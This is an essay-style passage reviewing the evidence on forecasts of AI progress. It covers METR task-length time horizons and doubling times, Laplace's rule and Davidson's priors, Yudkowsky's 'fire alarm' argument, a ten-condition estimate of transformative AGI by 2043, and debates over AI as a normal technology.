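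By 2025 AI systems were reaching the maximum score on many benchmarks soon after the benchmarks were released, so scores on one benchmark could not show a long trend. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, instead measured the length of the tasks that models could complete, which could keep rising. Length here means the time a task takes skilled people. METR timed them on tasks, mostly in software, that took from a few seconds to many hours, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

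| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the fifth from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. A horizon of one hour does not mean that a model can work for an hour, or do everything a person does in an hour. It is also weak evidence of how a model would do on tasks unlike the ones METR chose, such as those that involve other people or have no clear test of success.

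METR first reported in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time were a little longer. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, a stricter version of the measure.

Small differences in the doubling time soon become large differences in the forecast. In two years, a one-hour horizon grows to about 11 hours if it doubles every seven months, 64 hours if every four months, and nearly 300 hours if every 89 days. The fastest rate comes from the shortest record, so it is the riskiest to extrapolate.

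In April and May 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long it would be by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so almost all of the growth the panel expected by December had already happened.

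The median expert also expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would grow from three hours to eight in about six months, so the experts were predicting that the trend would slow a great deal. Planned Obsolescence forecast the 50% horizon in January 2026 and by early March considered that forecast clearly too low.

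It may be hard to tell who is right, because METR regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs to see the model fail at enough long tasks. If it has few tasks that take people more than 16 hours, the curve it fits to the results extends beyond most of the data and depends heavily on a handful of results. METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to pay skilled people to spend several days on each one.

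### Forecasts that moved later

Some recent forecasts have moved later. In 2023 the Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a particular set of tests, was about 2026. On 26 July 2026 it was August 2028. Zhang and colleagues contacted people who had answered the 2016 survey and compared new answers from 49 of them with their earlier ones. Their 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people the change could be due to chance.

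A predicted date can move later even when nothing disappointing has happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in each year until it does. The median date is then about three years away. If a year passes without the event, the median date is still about three years away, so it has moved a year later although the forecaster has not changed her mind. The two-year shift on Metaculus took about three years, so most of it could have happened this way. Sarma and colleagues describe much larger shifts toward earlier dates, both on Metaculus and in other kinds of forecast.

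### Tests early, adoption late?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, says that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The olympiad and MATH results fit this well, as do radiology and driverless taxis. Electric motors also took decades to change how factories worked.

However, different people made the two groups of forecasts, and for different reasons. The forecasts about tests come mostly from contests and panels that published every question. The best-known forecasts about the use of AI are statements by Hinton, Musk and others that people remember because they failed. A collection of confident dismissals of chatbots from 2020 would instead suggest that people adopt AI faster than forecast.

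The choice of tests also affects how accurate forecasts turn out to be. Researchers build new benchmarks when current systems do too well on the old ones, so they look for problems on which AI scores close to zero. Those scores can only rise, so the forecasters who expect little change are the ones who will be wrong. But in Steinhardt's contest, progress was slower than forecast on a test of whether systems could resist deliberately altered images. Robots that fold laundry also came later than forecast, even though that forecast concerned performance rather than adoption.

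The 2025 survey gives the fairest comparison because the same respondents answered both kinds of question about the same year. They were close on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Contrary to the slogan, they underestimated revenue by almost half. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem, but that share measures worry about AI more than use of it.

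Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, because customers may be paying for experiments that they later abandon. It is also concentrated in a few kinds of work, such as programming, where a company can start using AI without the new equipment or legal changes that taxis and hospitals need.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts separately when AI will be able to do knowledge work and how soon it will be used for it. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post and co-wrote AI 2027, gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of office and other knowledge jobs, and a 50% chance that it will be doing half of that work within ten years of being able to. He notes that after personal computers became invaluable for most jobs, it took about 20 years for them to be used in those jobs, and that AI companies' revenue has so far grown faster than computer companies' revenue did at the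 same stage.

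## What the record supports about forecasts of machine intelligence

People who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive often draw opposite lessons from the same history of forecasts. Some point to the founders of AI, whose predicted dates passed without success, and others to the scientists who dismissed flight. Many of these writers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly the same as human-level AI, although definitions differ.

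### The promises that failed

Herbert Simon, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky all expected machines to match people before 2000. Later forecasters usually chose a date 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Every forecast whose date has passed was wrong. Today's enthusiasts also name dates within a decade or two, so it seems sensible to disbelieve them too.

The unbroken record of failed forecasts is weaker evidence against new ones than it seems, because until human-level AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed must have failed. The same was true of forecasts of powered flight in 1902. The missed dates are better evidence about the methods used to choose them. Simon and Minsky judged progress by chess and logic, which turned out to be poor guides to progress on other tasks. A forecaster who extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete may also be wrong, but probably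 for different reasons.

### Seventy years without success

A listener who ignores the old dates still needs an estimate of her own. She could count the years in which researchers have tried and failed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and starts by considering every value of that chance equally likely. After n years without success,

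chance of success within m more years = m/(n + m + 1)

For the 20 years from 2026, the answer depends on when the count starts:

- Counting from 1956, when AI research began, it is 20/(70 + 20 + 1), or 22%.
- Counting from 2012, when large neural networks began to win image recognition contests, it is 20/(14 + 20 + 1), or 57%.

These figures only illustrate how much the choice of reference class can matter. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could still get answers this different if one counts all AI research as attempts and the other counts only research with modern methods.

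Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found a more basic fault in the calculation. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within the first ten, which is too high to expect of an ambitious research project. Davidson, writing for Open Philanthropy, let the forecaster set a lower first-year chance. If that chance is 1/k, then under his usual settings the chance of success in the next m years, after n years without success, is m/(n + m + k − 1). This is Laplace's rule when k is 2. The table applies the formula to the 20 years from 2026.

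| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 22% | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 15% |
| 1 in 300 | 5% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2% |

The starting date hardly matters if the first-year chance is realistic, but the choice of first-year chance matters a great deal. To choose it, Davidson had to compare AGI with other projects. One of his reference classes was ambitious technologies that scientists were seriously trying to build. He listed 11 scientific and technological successes with a median completion time of 75 years, which by his formula would mean a first-year chance of about 1 in 76. But such a list leaves out unfinished projects, because they have no completion time. Davidson settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 in the middle, and called all his arguments for it fairly weak.

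He also tried counting researchers' working time or computing power instead of calendar years. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 contained more "trials" than the same number of earlier years. His middle estimate for the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using working time and 15% using computing power. He combined these versions, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% probability by 2100.

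A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's model, called the model useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" at building AGI would be. Davidson replies to this kind of objection that the trials are just a convenient way to produce a spread of dates, and that his results depend on the inputs. He admits a more serious limitation, which is that the model describes what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much research had been done and that it had not yet succeeded. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems were still far from AGI. Systems have since improved faster than most forecasters expected, so the evidence the model leaves out may now justify a higher estimate.

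His work still provides a good reply to people who cite seventy years of failure. If the yearly chance of achieving AGI started at 1 in 300, those failures have reduced it only to 1 in 370. Someone who gives AGI almost no chance in the next 20 years needs another reason, such as a belief that the problem was always likely to take many centuries.

### Experts who doubted that success was near

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls that Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi both thought success was distant or unlikely two or three years before they achieved it. He argues that experts who can't see how to build something feel the same whether it is fifty years away or two, so their doubts reveal little about whether it is near or far.

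Yudkowsky argues that the date of a breakthrough depends on the few people who know most, and that even most experts know less than those few. He also argues that researchers judge a problem's difficulty by their current tools, which soon improve. He asked people on Twitter how many years back one would have to go to find a time when everything the whole field could do with neural networks could be done by a single graduate student today in a week. The most common answer was five years.

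At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them. The other said AI would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50% and 60%. Within a few months a paper reported up to 70%, which was still consistent with the prediction. Yudkowsky thought that people who had such difficulty predicting two years ahead should not be confident about what AI could do in ten.

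The essay's title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room. In later versions, students on their own responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. A fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. Yudkowsky predicted that no achievement short of AGI itself would have this effect. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that AI has now reached several milestones proposed as signs that AGI is near, such as winning at Go and passing a Turing test, but there is still no general agreement that it is.

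But respected researchers have been less afraid of looking foolish than he expected. In May 2023 many of them, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction. According to Fisher and Severini, the UN Secretary-General responded with policy proposals less than two weeks later.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave a good reply to its historical examples. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until she gets a 1 should expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. Her last estimate will look badly wrong, although it was right given what she knew. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, an expert who expects to wait about twenty years is right every year until it arrives, and the chance that it will arrive within the next two years is always about 10%. The Wright and Fermi cases may therefore not show poor judgement. But plans still need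 to allow for an early arrival, even when the expected wait is long.

Experts' doubts could still be useful evidence. Suppose that 90% of experts are doubtful when success is at least two years away, and 60% when it is closer. If the chance of success within two years initially seemed to be 10%, hearing from one doubtful expert should lower that estimate to about 7%. It should stay at 10% only if experts are equally doubtful in both cases. A few famous successes can't establish that, and Yudkowsky accepts that Fermi knew he was close in the last three months before he succeeded. A commenter in MetaFilter's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) objected that AI has had the opposite problem, because people had been predicting it within ten years for longer than the commenter had been alive.

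### Science fiction writers and transformative AI

Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. He quotes a common objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, who asks how good past thinkers were at predicting the future. Karnofsky answers by pointing to the grading of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, who got between a third and a half of their long-range predictions right with little apparent effort. Today's AI forecasters have surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports and practised stating probabilities. He expects them to do better than the novelists, but thinks their forecasts would deserve serious attention even if they did no better.

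The hit rate of a mixed collection of forecasts doesn't show how likely any one of them is to come true. Asimov correctly predicted that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, while Clarke was wrong that by 2010 huge factories might use fusion power to extract metals from the sea. Transformative AI is more like Clarke's factories, because it would be a large change with many requirements. Other reference classes also look worse than the mixed collection. Graders found 52% of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 flatly false, and no forecast that human-level AI would arrive by a date now past has come true.

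It is also uncertain how much the extra work helps, because Wise found little benefit from expertise and later gradings could not show which methods work best. Karnofsky's evidence is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because it covers decades, but it gives much less support to any particular probability for transformative AI.

### Ten conditions for transformative AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) bases its forecast on what would have to happen for transformative AGI to arrive by that date. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had won prizes in forecasting competitions. He and Allyn-Feuer both thought AGI was likely to arrive eventually.

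The contest defined AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to require machines already working at large scale by 2043, including in physical jobs, so software that replaced every driver would not be enough. They estimated the probability of each condition assuming the earlier ones had been met.

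| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| Machines learn skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour for one person's work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Companies build enough chips and power stations | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning of danger | 90% |
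| War does not prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depression does not prevent it | 95% |

The first three conditions have a joint probability of 3.8%. Including the requirements for robots, chips and power reduces it to 1.1%, and accounting for the five possible interruptions reduces it to 0.4%. The argument's strength is that it makes readers consider the many futures in which AI makes astonishing progress but still falls short of doing nearly all human work.

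The obvious objection is that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit this, but say they left out no alternative routes and accounted for how the conditions affect each other. For example, they expected companies to build chip factories far faster if AGI were close.

This defence does not fully account for timing. Companies would have 13 years to build the robots and chips if machines could do human work cheaply by 2030, but only one year if that happened in 2042. In the first case, a war that delayed them by two years might not matter. A single probability for each later condition has to average over these cases, which is hard to do by intuition. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave lower odds at first, but after a few decades their odds were within a factor of two of those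 from his simple model, because nobody knows how many steps remain.

The 16% for cost lowers the total most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based it on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, at least a million times Moravec's figure. They thought AGI might need 10,000 times more or less computing than that. A language model needs roughly two calculations per stored number for each word or part of a word it writes. If Llama-3.1-405B writes 100 of these a second, it uses about 80 trillion calculations a second, less than a millionth of 10²⁰. The model does only some of what a brain does, but the comparison suggests that AI can do much useful work with far less computing than they assumed.

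"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely" gives estimates for software that look too low as of October 2026, since AI can now complete some programming tasks that take skilled people many hours. Its skepticism about robots has held up better. No war, pandemic, depression or law has stopped the industry, but 17 years remain until 2043. If each of the paper's first three conditions had a 90% chance and its other estimates stayed the same, the overall probability would be 7.6%. Leaving out the condition about robots, for someone interested only in work on a computer, would raise it to about 13%.

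An estimate as low as 0.4% also makes no allowance for a mistake in the method. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the list of conditions is badly wrong, in which case AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2043. The overall chance is then 3.4% (0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 30%), more than eight times as high.

### Different views of history

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 gave about a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2042. The paper's estimate of 0.4% is lower partly because it requires the machines to be in widespread use, but that requirement alone doesn't explain such a large gap.

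Fisher and Severini argue that such disputes are more about how history and technological change work than about the technology itself. They call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". They say both sides must answer three questions that science cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and how anyone would recognize it, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether technological progress will accelerate, stay steady or slow down. On the last question, skeptics can cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so each new advance takes more work.

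Fisher and Severini think transformationalists bear the heavier burden of proof because they need a favourable answer to all three questions. But a machine that does nearly all human work would transform the economy even if philosophers denied that it was intelligent. Building one would require only enough progress to get there, not endless exponential growth. People who say AGI is at least fifty years away are also making a long-range prediction, and they need evidence for it.

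Some of the dispute is about checkable facts. Forecasters disagreed about when AI would reach a gold-medal standard in mathematics, which it did in 2025. Still, according to Sarma and colleagues, even people who work together, have similar training and see the same evidence often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. One would expect this if views of history explain part of the disagreement.

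### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is the best-known recent case for gradual change. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, but they object to treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, their early adoption, and the later changes people make to suit them. For example, a language model is an invention and a programming tool that uses it is a product, so tests of the model don't show whether the tool is useful.

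The slow spread of electric motors and driverless taxis supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology. Their forecast is harder to grade because they did not give probabilities, but their essay includes predictions meant to test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its members expect AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years, with each version helping to build a better one. They think the resulting systems would be so capable that estimates based on the limits of present AI would no longer matter. This is a real difference from the usual historical comparisons, because neither electricity nor the telephone could research how to improve itself.

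Self-improvement might still produce a smaller acceleration than the AI Futures Project expects. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in AI research ten times as fast, but the other 20%, such as waiting for long experiments, takes as long as before. A project then takes 28% of its former time (0.8/10 + 0.2), so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time, research would go only five times as fast. The AI Futures Project could answer that better AI would find ways to shorten the remaining work too. The disagreement therefore depends partly on what limits AI research, which outsiders can't easily measure.

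Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in capability. They suggest that planners reconsider long timelines if AI does more than half of this research or can by itself complete software projects lasting several weeks. AI companies are in the best position to track AI's share of the research, but may be reluctant to publish it.

### What is different about forecasting AI

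Besides self-acceleration, AI differs from earlier technologies in that there is no agreement on what would count as achieving it. People argued about how far a flying machine had to go, but everyone could see whether it had left the ground. With AI, two forecasters may name different years only because they have different machines in mind, and they could still disagree about who was right after both years had passed.

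AI forecasters get much faster feedback than Carty or Strauss did. They can learn from a new benchmark within months whether they expected too little, and some adjusted their forecasts after the surprises of 2022. But Sarma and colleagues note that AI often reaches the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years. Feedback on next year's test scores is also weak evidence of whether a forecaster understands the next twenty years.

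Many of the people who know most about AI also profit from forecasts about it. A company that says AGI is close may find it easier to attract money and staff, and nobody can prove it wrong for years. Warnings can also serve commercial interests. Fisher and Severini quote Marc Andreessen, who accuses some company heads of warning about AI to get regulations that keep out competitors. Andreessen invests in AI, so he has his own reasons to oppose regulation.

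Large investments are better evidence than speeches, since the investors can lose their money. But an investor can profit from rising expectations by selling before anyone learns whether AGI will arrive. Belief in a race can speed up the technology, because companies and governments spend more when they fear that a rival will get there first.

Bell's letters show that a forecaster with a financial interest can be right, but such an interest is a reason to look for forecasters with no stake in the answer, or with a stake in the opposite answer. Sanders, for example, gave transformative AGI less than a 1% chance while working for a company trying to build it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

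### Forecasting habits with evidence behind them

*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage 2015) summarized earlier research as showing that short-range technology forecasts usually do better than long-range ones, quantitative forecasts better than qualitative ones, and AI predictions based on a model better than those based on intuition. Mullins later graded forecasts and found no clear decline in accuracy beyond ten years, so the advantage of short-range forecasts is less secure than it seemed.

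Forecasters should give a date and a probability, because a claim like "AI will soon replace programmers" can never be proved wrong. A forecast like "There is a 30% chance that half of today's programming jobs in the United States will be gone by the end of 2032" can be given a Brier score, and a set of such forecasts can reveal overconfidence. The main evidence for this practice is that it lets forecasters find their errors, as the Weather Bureau did with its rain forecasts. No experiment has shown that it makes 20-year forecasts of AI more accurate.

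Forecasters should also predict what AI will be able to do separately from how much people will use it. Hinton's advice about radiologists shows the danger of confusing the two. Separate forecasts also help when adoption is faster than expected, as in 2025, when AI companies' revenue grew faster than expected.

The range around a forecast should widen the further ahead it looks. Farmer and Lafond's tests on thousands of past costs strongly support this, at least for costs. A widening range also makes sense for forecasts of the length of tasks that AI can complete, because estimates of the doubling time differ and the forecasts based on them move further apart with each year ahead.

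Frequent revision matters most when the subject changes quickly. In 2026, a new model almost reached the Forecasting Research Institute panel's December forecast for the 80% time horizon before the survey closed. A forecaster who updates once a year could spend most of that year relying on an outdated forecast. Revision works best when old forecasts stay public, because otherwise forecasters can keep moving the date without anyone knowing how often they were wrong.
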